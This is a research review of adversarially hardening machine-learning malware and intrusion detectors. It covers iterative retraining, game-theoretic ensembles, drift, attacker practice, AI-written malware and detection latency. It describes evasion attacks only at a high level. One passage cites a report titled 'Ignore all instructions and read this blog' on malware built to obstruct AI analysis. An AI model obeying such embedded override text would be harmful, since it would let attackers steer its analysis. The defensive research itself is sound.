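Even a better search cannot find an alteration that the perturbation set excludes. Bostani and colleagues' network, trained on one realistic attack, had almost no resistance to another. Jin and Apostolaki's traffic classifiers held up well against attackers with unforeseen abilities, but most of those attackers' changes were of a familiar kind.

Attack researchers have changed their methods in response to hardening. Li and colleagues describe how adversarial training became effective against attacks that append bytes, replace instructions or move code around. MalGuise, a newer attack, instead changes how a program jumps from one part of its code to another. A defender who had hardened a detector against the older attacks would have had to add this kind of change to the training data and retrain.

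### Training as a leader–follower game

When attackers keep probing, the defender's problem resembles a leader–follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The defender leads by committing to a detector, and the attacker observes it and looks for the disguise that best evades it. A sensible defender therefore chooses the detector that will perform best after the attacker has responded.

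Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*(\theta)),\, y_i\big), \qquad \delta_i^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x_i)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The average is over the n training files, and δᵢ* is the attacker's best alteration of file i against the detector with parameters θ. L is the defender's loss, and L_atk is what the attacker wants to maximise. If the two are the same, this is the ordinary min-max objective. They may differ in practice. For example, an attacker gains nothing by lowering a file's score further once it is below the detector's threshold, but doing so would still raise the defender's loss.

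Jurečková and colleagues approximated the solution by repeatedly training a detector, attacking it, and adding the successful adversarial examples to the training data. They trained a new detector each round because they used random forests, which have no gradient to follow and so cannot be adjusted slightly after each batch as neural networks can.

The training set also included the examples from every earlier round. Suppose an attacker has two disguises, A and B, and the defender trains only on the latest one. The attacker can use A until the detector catches it, switch to B, and return to A once the detector no longer catches it. Training on both sets of examples makes this cycle less likely.

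### One round of retraining or several

The attack in these tests, MAB-malware, edits Windows programs and learns from the detector's responses which edits work best. Jurečková and colleagues chose three malware families on which the attack was known to work well: Mokes, Strab and DCRat. For each family, they compared an unhardened detector, one retrained once, and one retrained over several rounds. The table gives the share of malicious test files that evaded each detector.

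| Family | No hardening | One retraining | Repeated rounds | New adversarial examples in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

One round of hardening was nearly enough for Mokes, helped moderately for Strab, and did almost nothing for DCRat. Repeated rounds worked for all three without reducing ordinary accuracy, which rose from 90% to 98% for Strab. Tsipras and colleagues saw similar accuracy gains from hardening on images when training examples were few.

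The gap between one round of retraining and several is large enough to take seriously, especially for DCRat. It supports the earlier distinction between one-shot retraining and methods that repeatedly search for new weak points. Tong and colleagues also used repeated rounds, as did Jin and Apostolaki, but neither group isolated the effect of repetition in this way.

The near-perfect final figures deserve more caution because the test sets were small. Each family had 250 malicious and 250 benign samples, and the percentages imply only about 50 malicious test files. The 1.89% for Strab is one file out of 53. Zero evasions among 50 files would be compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 6%. The tests also had too few benign files to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, because a single false alarm would be about 2%.

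Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For Mokes, after the first retraining, the attack found at least 130 new adversarial examples among the training files, yet only three of 48 test files evaded the detector. Repeating the whole experiment several times would show how much such results vary.

The most serious limit is that training and testing used the same attack. In the DCRat case, the attack produced 155 successful examples in each of three rounds and then apparently none. The detector may have learned what makes DCRat malicious, or it may have learned to recognise traces that MAB-malware leaves in a file, since only malicious files in the training data had such traces. Running a different attack, or applying the same edits to benign files, would help distinguish these explanations.

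Hardening also increased the number of queries an attacker needed. For Mokes, a successful evasion took an average of 16 queries against the original detector and 932 after one retraining. For Strab, the average rose from 31 to 3,118 over the repeated rounds, although the 3,118 comes from the single file that escaped. Some of this extra work falls on the defender too, because each new round of training runs the attack against a detector that is harder to fool.

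### Games between mixtures of attacks and detectors

A defender can also prepare for attackers who switch among several methods. Suppose attack 1 evades detector A 80% of the time and detector B 20% of the time, while attack 2 evades A 10% of the time and B 60%. If the defender always uses A, the attacker chooses attack 1 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the defender always uses B, the attacker chooses attack 2 and succeeds 60% of the time.

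The defender can do better by picking a detector at random for each input. If p is the probability of using A, the two attacks succeed with these probabilities:

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.1p + 0.6(1-p)$$

They are equal, at about 42%, when p = 4/11. The attacker then cannot gain by changing attacks. If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability 5/11, the defender cannot gain by changing detectors either, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Jurečková and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Dritsoula and others that also recommends random classification rules against attackers who try to imitate normal behaviour.

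Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues used a similar game in *A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (2025) to build NashAE, which detects malware from its network traffic. NashAE combines four simple classifiers by weighting them instead of choosing one at random. In the game, the attacker adjusts the weights on a set of attacks to raise their success rate, and the defender adjusts the weights on the classifiers to lower it. In Jurečková and colleagues' game, by contrast, the attacker keeps one method and the defender retrains the whole model.

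Zhuang and colleagues tested NashAE on two datasets of malicious traffic, CTU13 and Datacon. On CTU13, NashAE and two earlier defences, Omni and NashRL, all detected more than 80% of the altered traffic when the attacker used a fixed mixture of attacks. An attacker who adjusted the mixture to the detector cut Omni's detection rate to 22%, while NashAE and NashRL stayed at about 80%. NashAE stabilised after about 15 rounds.

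The headline improvement of 58 percentage points is the gap between NashAE and Omni. NashRL is a fairer comparison because it also uses a game, and NashAE beat it by only 2.5 points on CTU13. On Datacon, where the researchers doubled the strength of the attack, NashAE detected up to 75% and NashRL less than 60%.

These results support training against an attacker who adapts, but a fifth to a quarter of the altered traffic still got through, so the protection was much less complete than in Jurečková and colleagues' tests. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because the detectors, data and attacks all differ. Zhuang and colleagues also altered feature vectors under rules meant to keep them valid, and acknowledge that changing the traffic itself would be more realistic.

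NashAE's performance on ordinary traffic is uncertain. Its published precision and recall are exactly the same as those of two standard methods, AdaBoost on CTU13 and bagging on Datacon, which could be a copying error.

### How hardened detectors age

Drift affects hardened detectors too. The usual remedy is active learning, in which experts label a selection of new files and the defender retrains on them. *Trident* (2026) describes this as effective, but slow and costly because it depends on expert labels.

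Routine updates can undo a detector's hardening. McFadden and colleagues applied active learning to hardened Android detectors and found that it restored the accuracy lost to drift but reduced robustness. A modified procedure, Robust AL, maintained both accuracy and robustness. Defenders therefore need to retest robustness after each update, even if the detector's accuracy on unmodified samples looks good.

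A defender may have to repeat the search for adversarial examples over the whole training set at every update, not just over the new data. When Li and colleagues trained monthly against PGD, the attack's success rate fell to as little as 3.2% if the search covered both the older and the new data, but was 28.6% if it covered only the new data. Covering the older data added little protection against MalGuise. These results come from two attacks on one detector, so they don't establish a general rule.

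How practical that is depends on how often the detector needs updating. Li and colleagues' slowest form of hardening took 18.4 hours. If a defender ran it for four rounds, as Jurečková and colleagues did for Mokes, an update would take about three days, which would suit a monthly schedule but not a daily one.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares three schedules: never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a statistical test finds that the data have changed. The third aims to reduce the number of updates, which matters more when each update includes a search for adversarial examples. However, a disguised file may resemble benign software closely enough to evade both the detector and the statistical test.

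Many organisations cannot retrain their detectors. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) explain in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that an organisation that buys an intrusion detector often has no access to its training data or internal settings. The vendor has to harden the detector and decide how often to repeat the process.

### When ordinary retraining weakens an attack

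Updating a detector frequently can itself be a defence, because an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested this with three intrusion detectors trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They retrained each detector daily on a random sample of all the traffic seen so far, without any adversarial examples. The attacker knew everything about the detector as it was on the first day, and used that knowledge to attack that day and on each of the next two days.

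The table gives the share of malicious flows that each detector caught under PGD.

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

One ordinary update removed most of the attack's effect. But the fully connected network still missed 10% to 14% of the altered flows, and did slightly worse on the second day than on the first. Results for two other gradient attacks were similar.

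The recovery may be smaller on a real network. The dataset contains staged attacks recorded on particular days, so a new day's data may change the detector more than an ordinary day's traffic would. The attacker also changed feature vectors directly. In addition, elShehaby and Matrawy note that an update can make the detector vulnerable to inputs it previously classified correctly.

This finding is compatible with McFadden and colleagues' result that ordinary updates reduce robustness. elShehaby and Matrawy attacked the updated detector using outdated knowledge, while McFadden and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of its current state. Retraining can therefore defeat adversarial examples that an attacker has already prepared while leaving the updated detector just as easy to fool with new ones.

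Suppose a defender updates a detector every 30 days, each update makes all existing disguises useless, and an attacker needs two days to find a new one. Evasion then works for 28 of every 30 days, or 93% of the time. If hardening raises the attacker's search time to 20 days, evasion works only a third of the time. The defender could get the same result without hardening by updating every three days. Hardening may therefore help less than it seems to if it also slows updates.

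Updating a detector is unlikely to make every disguise useless. elShehaby and Matrawy expect an update to have little effect on random changes made without knowledge of the model, although they did not test this. A strategy learned against one detector may also survive an update better than finished examples do. McFadden and colleagues trained REPLICANT on a substitute detector, then applied the learned strategy to a different target. The attack success rate was 82% higher, in relative terms, than when they reused the examples that had fooled the substitute. They did not present this as a test of updates, but it suggests that an attacker need not start again after each update.

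### What real attackers are known to do

*Trident* cites research that found that malware authors often submit early versions of their code to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, study the results and revise the code until no product detects it. This trial and error requires no knowledge of a model's parameters.

There is much less evidence that attackers compute adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a conclusion by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. Such attacks may still have happened, since a successful evasion may go unnoticed, but simpler methods would explain most known cases.

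Collections of real-world incidents can exaggerate the problem. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Academics carried out some of these attacks against real products without malicious intent, and it is unclear who else would want to. In other cases, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

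Intrusion detectors are harder to probe than antivirus products. A malware author can scan a file in private, but an outsider sending traffic into a network cannot see the detector's alerts. Apruzzese and colleagues add that the detector is among the best-protected parts of a network, so an attacker who can access it has already defeated the network's defences. They found that few studies of attacks on intrusion detectors assumed realistic conditions.

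elShehaby and Matrawy looked for attacks that avoid these objections and found three possible routes, each with serious drawbacks. Random changes to traffic sometimes make it easier to detect. Attackers can try to infer the detector's decisions from signs such as response times, but these also vary with the load on the network. They can train a substitute detector, but the example that elShehaby and Matrawy examined assumed access to half of the target's training data.

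### AI-assisted attackers in 2025 and 2026

Attackers now use AI to write and change malware. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to rewrite themselves and hide from defenders. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had found that AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. That count covers attacks that used AI in any way, so it does not measure how many evaded a learned detector.

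SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an ordinary example of such an attack, a June 2026 intrusion investigated by the security company Huntress. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran an AI-written script to map the network, and used legitimate cloud tools to remove data. Because the script was unique, antivirus signatures would not have recognised it. Huntress's account contains no sign that the attacker optimised the script against a particular detector.

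AI-written malware has not been especially successful so far. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had reached real users' machines (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*). In Unit 42's own account, *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) writes that existing behaviour-based detection stops AI-written code before it runs. The company sells such detection. Its sample can also include only malware that researchers found and linked to AI, so the true success rate may be higher.

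*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, October 2026), a report from Cisco's security research team Talos, describes techniques that some malware authors are developing to obstruct automated AI analysis. This is direct evidence that attackers are adapting to defenders' use of AI, but the report covers every layer of such analysis and does not establish that attackers are optimising files against a malware classifier.

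A newly written program is mainly a drift problem for a learned detector, because nobody has searched for the version that this detector handles worst. Quick updates and behaviour-based detection address drift more directly than min-max training does.

Attackers therefore seem to have little need for optimised evasion at present, although that could change faster for malware than for network intrusion. REPLICANT needs only a detector's verdicts, which malware authors already receive when they scan their drafts. They mainly lack the expertise and effort to automate the search, and AI coding tools could reduce how much of each they need. Network attackers, by contrast, would still have to find out whether the detector had noticed them.

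## Speed and throughput of hardened detectors in operation

A hardened detector decides as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, because min-max training changes only the weights. Nasir and colleagues timed an ordinary intrusion detector and two hardened ones, and all three took 0.8 milliseconds per decision on hardware they do not name. The ordinary network had about three times as many weights as the hardened ones, so it would have been slower if arithmetic had taken most of the time. The 0.8 milliseconds is therefore probably mostly fixed overhead, such as starting the software for each input.

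Hardening can still slow a detector if it requires a larger network. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) gives an idea of how much slower a larger model can be by comparing XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with a language model adapted to classify network flows. Their F1 scores differed by less than 0.004 on each of two datasets, but XGBoost processed flows more than 800 times as fast. Other delays come from computing features, waiting for a flow to finish, and running extra defences with each decision.

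### How much time a detector has

A detector on a 10-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link has very little time to process each packet. The smallest packet takes up 84 bytes (672 bits) of the link's capacity, including the required gap before the next packet. A link full of such packets carries 14.88 million a second, or one every 67 nanoseconds. A detector that processes packets in parallel on 100 processor cores can spend longer on each, up to 6.7 microseconds.

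Most learned detectors score flows, and there are fewer flows than packets. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), detectors built from decision trees took between 8.6 and 37.3 microseconds per flow on one core, within the study's budget of 100 microseconds. One core could therefore process between 27,000 and 117,000 flows a second. If flows on the full link averaged 100 packets each, two to six cores would keep up.

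An attacker can overwhelm a detector, without fooling its model, by sending a flood of packets with forged sender addresses. Every packet can then look like a new flow, which would raise the load on the same detectors to roughly 130 to 550 cores.

File scanning allows more time per file. Jurečková and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky's figure of 500,000 malicious files detected a day in 2025, or about six a second. But a scanner must also check benign files. If one file in a thousand is malicious, finding 500,000 malicious ones means scanning 500 million files a day, or about 5,800 a second.

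The acceptable delay also depends on what has to wait for the decision. An inline detector holds each packet or message until it has classified it, so any delay slows the network. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses a limit of 4 milliseconds for messages in electrical substations, where equipment may need to open a circuit breaker immediately. A detector that only raises alerts can examine a copy of the traffic while the original passes through. It can spend longer on each flow if it keeps up on average, but an attack continues in the meantime. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) puts the typical requirement for real-time systems at less than a few milliseconds per flow. A file scanner usually delays one user or one email, so a few tenths of a second may go unnoticed.

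### Delay before and after the model runs

The model's own calculation is often a small part of the time between the start of an attack and the response. Dash and Acken (2026), in *Intrusion Detection Latency*, reviewed 90 papers on intrusion detection and found that researchers used "latency" inconsistently or without defining it. Some meant the model's calculation, others meant communication or total computing time, and others combined these. They propose splitting the total into three parts:

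$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{attacker}} + L_{\text{detector}} + L_{\text{response}}$$

The attacker controls one part of the total delay, the detection system determines another, and the last part comes after detection. The detection system's part depends on the network's layout as well as the detection method, because data may have to travel to a distant server before a model can classify it.

Suppose an attacker ties up a web server by holding a connection open for five minutes. A detector classifies the flow in 10 microseconds once it ends, and an administrator blocks the attacker 30 seconds later, about 330 seconds after the attack began. Doubling the model's computation time would add an unnoticeable 10 microseconds.

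The five-minute wait comes from scoring whole flows. Puccetti and Ceccarelli (2025), in *On detection latencies of network intrusion detectors*, point out that a detector trained on complete flows has to wait until the communication ends, by which time the attacker may have finished. An attacker can also keep the connection open to delay the decision. Flow-collecting software can limit the wait by closing each record after a set time, but the model then receives partial flows that may differ from the complete ones in its training data.

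Puccetti and Ceccarelli score data points in sequence and measure the distance from the first malicious point to the first one that the detector flags. They repeat this at several false positive rates, because a detector that is allowed more false positives raises the alarm sooner. They applied the method to a railway system, a smart monitoring board and an industrial sensor network. For the sensor network, they rearranged an existing dataset because no suitable one was available.

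By this measure, hardening can delay detection without slowing the model. If a detector catches each malicious packet independently with probability p, it raises its first alarm after an average of 1/p malicious packets. If hardening lowers p from 50% to 40% on undisguised attacks, the average rises from 2 packets to 2.5. If it raises p from 5% to 25% on disguised attacks, the average falls from 20 packets to 4. If malicious packets arrive once a second, both changes are far larger than any difference in computing time.

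Real packets are not independent. A disguise that hides one packet will probably hide the next, so a successful evasion may delay the alarm indefinitely.

### Measured decision times

Few studies have timed hardened intrusion detectors. *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* (2025) reports the slowest time, for an adversarially trained network that recognises denial-of-service attacks. The network reads traffic as a sequence of eight frames, much like a short video, and takes about 92 milliseconds on an RTX L40 graphics card. Letting it answer as soon as it is confident cuts this to 38 milliseconds. Both times exceed a 4-millisecond inline limit, and collecting the frames takes further time.

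At the other extreme, *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes an open-source detector for organisations with few resources. Its models are compiled into the program and take about a microsecond or less to run. The table compares these figures with others, though the times do not all cover the same work.

| Detector | Training | Time per decision | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML Defender | Ordinary | 0.00024–0.00106 ms | The model alone |
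| Trees with entropy features | Ordinary | 0.0086–0.0373 ms | Entropy features and the model |
| Substation autoencoder | Ordinary | 0.039 ms | One message at a time |
| Substation recurrent networks | Ordinary | 1.1–1.9 ms | One message at a time |
| Substation random forest | Ordinary | 21.8 ms | One message at a time |
| Nasir and colleagues' network | Adversarial | 0.8 ms | One inference |
| 3D network | Adversarial | 92 ms | Eight frames |

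A detector's speed depends far more on the type of model and how it runs than on whether it has been hardened. Even among tree detectors, the substation random forest took 21.8 milliseconds, nearly 600 times as long as the slowest one with entropy features, partly because the substation test called a general-purpose software library separately for every message. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* notes that processing messages in batches would be faster, but expects that the forest would still miss the limit without considerable engineering.

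Batching increases throughput but delays individual decisions. If flows arrive at 1,000 a second and the detector processes 64 at a time, the first flow in each batch waits 63 milliseconds for the last to arrive. If a graphics card then processes the batch in one millisecond, the average processing time is only 0.016 milliseconds per flow, but the first flow has waited 64 milliseconds for its decision.

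Hardened malware classifiers have even fewer published decision times, but a reasonable estimate is possible for MalConv, which reads raw bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) reports that an ordinary MalConv took four minutes to process a test set on one RTX 3090 graphics card. The files came from the same collection that Lucas and colleagues used for adversarial training. If the test set was also the same, it held 27,832 files, and each took about 9 milliseconds.

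Lucas and colleagues' hardened MalConv has the same structure as the original, so it should be equally fast. One such card could scan about 116 files a second, and 50 cards could handle the 5,800 a second in the earlier example. Adversarial training therefore seems unlikely to prevent MalConv from scanning files in real time.

### Defences that consult several models

Zhang and colleagues' ensemble of three networks reduced attack success more than one-shot retraining did, but it needs about three times the computation of one network. If the networks run in parallel, the ensemble takes only as long as its slowest network.

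*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) combines six classifiers with a check for adversarial inputs. The check measures how uncertain the ensemble is, how much its members disagree, and how far the flow lies from typical benign traffic. AMDS then predicts the type of attack and gives more weight to the classifiers that did best against that type. On a server with a Xeon E5-2680 v4 processor and a V100 graphics card, it processed 6,172 flows a second, or 0.16 milliseconds per flow.

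A second version is meant to save computation by letting flows skip the later checks when the ensemble is confident and its members agree. About 76.5% of flows skipped them, yet throughput fell to 4,989 flows a second, probably because all six classifiers still have to run on every flow. The skipped work is mainly a distance calculation over 77 features, which takes a modern processor very little time, and deciding which flows may skip it evidently takes longer.

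The 0.16 milliseconds is simply one second divided by the number of flows processed, so it says little about how long a flow waits when traffic is heavy. A standard result from queueing theory shows how much that can matter. If flows arrive at random and processing times also vary randomly, the average time in the system is:

$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

μ is the number of flows the detector can process per second, and λ is the number that arrive. When μ is 4,989, the average delay is 0.4 milliseconds if λ is 2,500 but 11 milliseconds if λ is 4,900. If λ is 6,000, the queue grows by about 1,000 flows every second, and after a minute a new flow waits 12 seconds. The detector must then drop traffic, let it through unchecked or delay it.

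On altered traffic from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, AMDS was 84.8% accurate, compared with 80.3% for an adversarially trained ensemble. Nearly all of the gain came from two simple alterations, which added random noise to the features or shifted them all by a fixed proportion. AMDS did slightly worse than the adversarially trained ensemble against gradient attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered traffic was 96.3%, compared with 99.3% for that ensemble. On UNSW-NB15, AMDS did no better than an ordinary ensemble.

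AMDS's check for adversarial inputs also seems weak at the chosen threshold. Olukola and Rahimi set the threshold so that about 10% of clean flows would raise an alarm, which at full speed could mean some 600 false alarms a second. But against attackers who knew how AMDS worked, the check flagged only 3.1% of the flows from the stronger of two attacks. Attack success was just 4.2%, so the classifiers must have resisted most of the alterations. Olukola and Rahimi acknowledge that testing against two such attacks cannot guarantee robustness.

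Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report that PAD-SMA, the two-model Android detector, has significant computational overhead. Running a second network of similar size should roughly double the arithmetic per app, which is manageable for small networks. The delay can be longer when the second model flags an app that the classifier labels benign. The defender can then treat the app as malicious, which adds false alarms, or set it aside for further analysis.

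Setting apps aside can take a lot of computing and time. Suppose a service checks a million apps a day and sends 5% of them to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs each app for two minutes. The service would need about 70 sandboxes running constantly, and each of those 50,000 apps would wait at least two minutes.

Li and colleagues, who developed PAD-SMA, tuned the second model to catch more attacks by increasing the weight of one training penalty tenfold. Its accuracy rose to 85.27% against an attack that makes malware imitate benign apps, but its F1 score on ordinary apps fell to 78.06%.

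Nasir and colleagues propose a check that would be difficult to run in operation. It measures how much each layer's output changes between an original input and an altered copy, but a deployed detector receives only one version of each flow. Generating the second version with their ten-step search would add at least ten forward and backward passes per flow. They also report that early exits cut decision time from 0.8 to 0.6 milliseconds, with 20% to 30% of flows leaving early. If 0.6 milliseconds is the time for those flows alone, the average across all flows falls only to about 0.75 milliseconds.

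Simpler checks take almost no time. Roshan, Zafar and Haque (2023), in *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods*, tried adding random noise to each input before classifying it, and accepting only predictions made with high confidence. The noise requires one random number per feature, and the confidence rule requires one comparison. The defender still has to decide what to do with flows that fail the confidence rule.

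### Cleaning or masking programs before classification

Lucas and colleagues describe several ways a defender can try to undo an attacker's changes before a program reaches the model. Against replacement attacks, which swap instructions for equivalent ones, the defender can rewrite every program into a standard form. Two versions that differ only in these swaps then become identical.

Standardising programs before classification works only if the defender knows every kind of swap the attacker used. It also requires disassembling each program and rewriting it many times, much as the attack does. Lucas and colleagues doubt that this is practical. Their shortened replacement attack took 132 seconds per program after they had optimised it. If standardising a program took as long, a defender would need nearly 800 parallel workers to keep up with six files a second.

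Displacement is harder to undo because the attacker can fill the gaps with instructions whose effect is difficult to work out. For example, a branch may depend on a condition that the attacker knows is always true but that an analysis tool cannot resolve. The tool then cannot safely remove the inserted code, because it cannot tell whether that code matters.

Replacing all non-executable bytes with zeros takes less work and greatly reduces the success of attacks that append bytes. But attackers can respond by making it unclear which bytes will execute.

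Random masking hides a quarter of the executable bytes and does not require such a detailed understanding of the code. It should add little computing time once the defender has found the executable bytes, but in Lucas and colleagues' tests it reduced ordinary detection by 40 percentage points while improving detection against displacement by 21. A defender with enough computing power can do better by classifying many randomly reduced versions of each file.

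### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. Huang and colleagues applied it to MalConv by deleting each byte of a file with a fixed probability, often 97% or more. They trained the network on these reduced files, then classified each test file by a vote over 1,000 reduced copies.

Unlike min-max training, smoothing can provide a certificate, meaning a guarantee that no change up to a certain size alters the decision. The argument is easiest to follow for an attacker who replaces r bytes. A reduced copy can change only if it keeps at least one of those bytes. If each byte disappears with probability p, all r of them disappear with probability pʳ, so at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes can change. If a share μ of the votes was originally for "malicious", the decision stays the same as long as:

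$$\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With p = 99.5%, the guarantee covers changes to 138 bytes if the vote is unanimous and 101 if 90% of the votes are for "malicious". Huang and colleagues proved that the same bound holds when the attacker can also insert and delete bytes. They had to estimate μ from another 4,000 copies, so each certificate holds with 95% probability.

These 5,000 runs per file take a long time. An ordinary MalConv processed the test set in four minutes, but with smoothing and certification it took 500 hours. On a smaller test set and a different machine, the time rose from five minutes to 65 hours. Huang and colleagues note that their code was unoptimised and deleted the bytes on the main processor instead of the graphics card, so better software would shorten these times.

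If the larger set held 27,832 files, each took about 65 seconds. A deployed detector would not need a certificate for every file, and the 1,000 runs for the decision alone should take about 13 seconds. Processing six files a second would then take about 75 graphics cards, while an ordinary or adversarially trained MalConv would need only one. Using fewer copies would reduce the computation but make the vote less precise. If the true vote share is 90%, the typical error is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 copies and 3 points with 100.

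Smoothing adds computation mainly each time the detector makes a decision, whereas min-max training adds it before deployment. Training the smoothed network on the larger dataset took 152 hours, only 9% longer than ordinary training.

Accuracy fell more on the larger dataset than on the smaller one. On the smaller dataset, deleting 99.5% of bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 96.5%, and the median guarantee covered 137 bytes. On the larger dataset, deleting 97% lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 92.1%, and the median guarantee covered only 22 bytes.

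A guarantee of 128 bytes covers the typical changes made by two published attacks that edit file headers, but other attacks change tens of thousands or millions of bytes. Smoothing still helped somewhat beyond the guarantee, reducing the displacement attack's success rate by 20 percentage points, and the smoothed model resisted four of six attacks better than the ordinary one. Adversarial training reduced displacement's success rate much more, though the tests were not identical.

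Defenders can strengthen the guarantee for malware by requiring fewer votes to call a file malicious. In one setting, this raised the median guarantee for malicious files from 137 to 578 bytes and lowered it for benign files to 10 bytes. This trade-off is sensible because few attackers want to make benign software look malicious. Huang and colleagues adjusted the underlying network to keep the false positive rate at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware hardly changed.

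DRSM, a method by Saha and others, needs far fewer runs. It divides a file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each one, and combines the results by vote. An attacker who overwrites a short stretch can affect at most two neighbouring chunks, so if 14 of 20 chunks looked malicious before the attack, at least 12 still will afterwards. The model reads each byte about once, so the computation should be close to that of an ordinary scan. However, inserting bytes near the start of the file shifts everything after them and can change every chunk. Huang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker will only overwrite one stretch, because many published attacks do more than that.

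Smoothing may suit network traffic better, since traffic models can be tiny. BARS, a smoothing method for traffic classifiers, adds random noise to a flow's features. A thousand runs of a model as fast as those in ML Defender would take between 0.24 and 1.06 milliseconds, which is within a limit of a few milliseconds per flow. But one core could then handle only about 940 to 4,200 flows a second.

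### Evidence from operation

Hardly anything has been published on how hardened detectors perform in operation. Nasir and colleagues, Olukola and Rahimi, Huang and colleagues, and the study of the 3D network all give processing times for defended detectors, but these come from recorded or prepared data. None of the four describes a live deployment or reports how long items wait as the load rises.

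*Robust DDoS-Attack Classification with 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods* estimates that adversarial training would cut daily operating costs from $113 to $7.40, assuming each false alarm costs $0.08 and each missed minute of attack costs $12.70. The saving is equivalent to missing about eight fewer minutes of attack a day. It is a forecast based on validation results and assumed traffic patterns, and it would change with either price.

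Roshan and colleagues use "real-time" in their title and describe an attack on live network traffic, but they created their adversarial examples from CICIDS2017, a recorded dataset. Researchers can use recorded data to test whether a model recognises an attack, although the data often lack the timing information needed to measure delay. Dash and Acken found this information incomplete in existing datasets, which may partly explain why so few studies measure the full delay.

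Evidence on update time is almost as scarce. In Li, Akil and Bertino's study of monthly malware updates, PGD training took less than an hour. For intrusion detection, Nasir and colleagues' figures imply that 20 passes over the data took 24 minutes with ordinary training and 56 minutes with standard adversarial training. Both detectors could therefore be retrained daily. The ordinary tree detectors with entropy features took between 1.5 and 65 seconds to train on one core, so a defender could update them many times an hour if new labels arrived that quickly.

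Updating a model takes computing time, but the defender also has to collect and label new data, check the false positive rate, retest robustness and install the model on every machine. Jurečková and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit an outdated model during such delays, but they do not measure how long the delays last.

Hardened detectors are therefore largely untested in real-time use. The available timings give no reason to expect that a small network hardened by min-max training would decide too slowly. A convincing test would replay traffic containing disguised attacks at increasing rates, and record the longest delays, the dropped packets and the share of attacks caught at each rate. It would then install a retrained model while the traffic continued, because a detector that normally keeps up may fall behind or miss attacks during an update.
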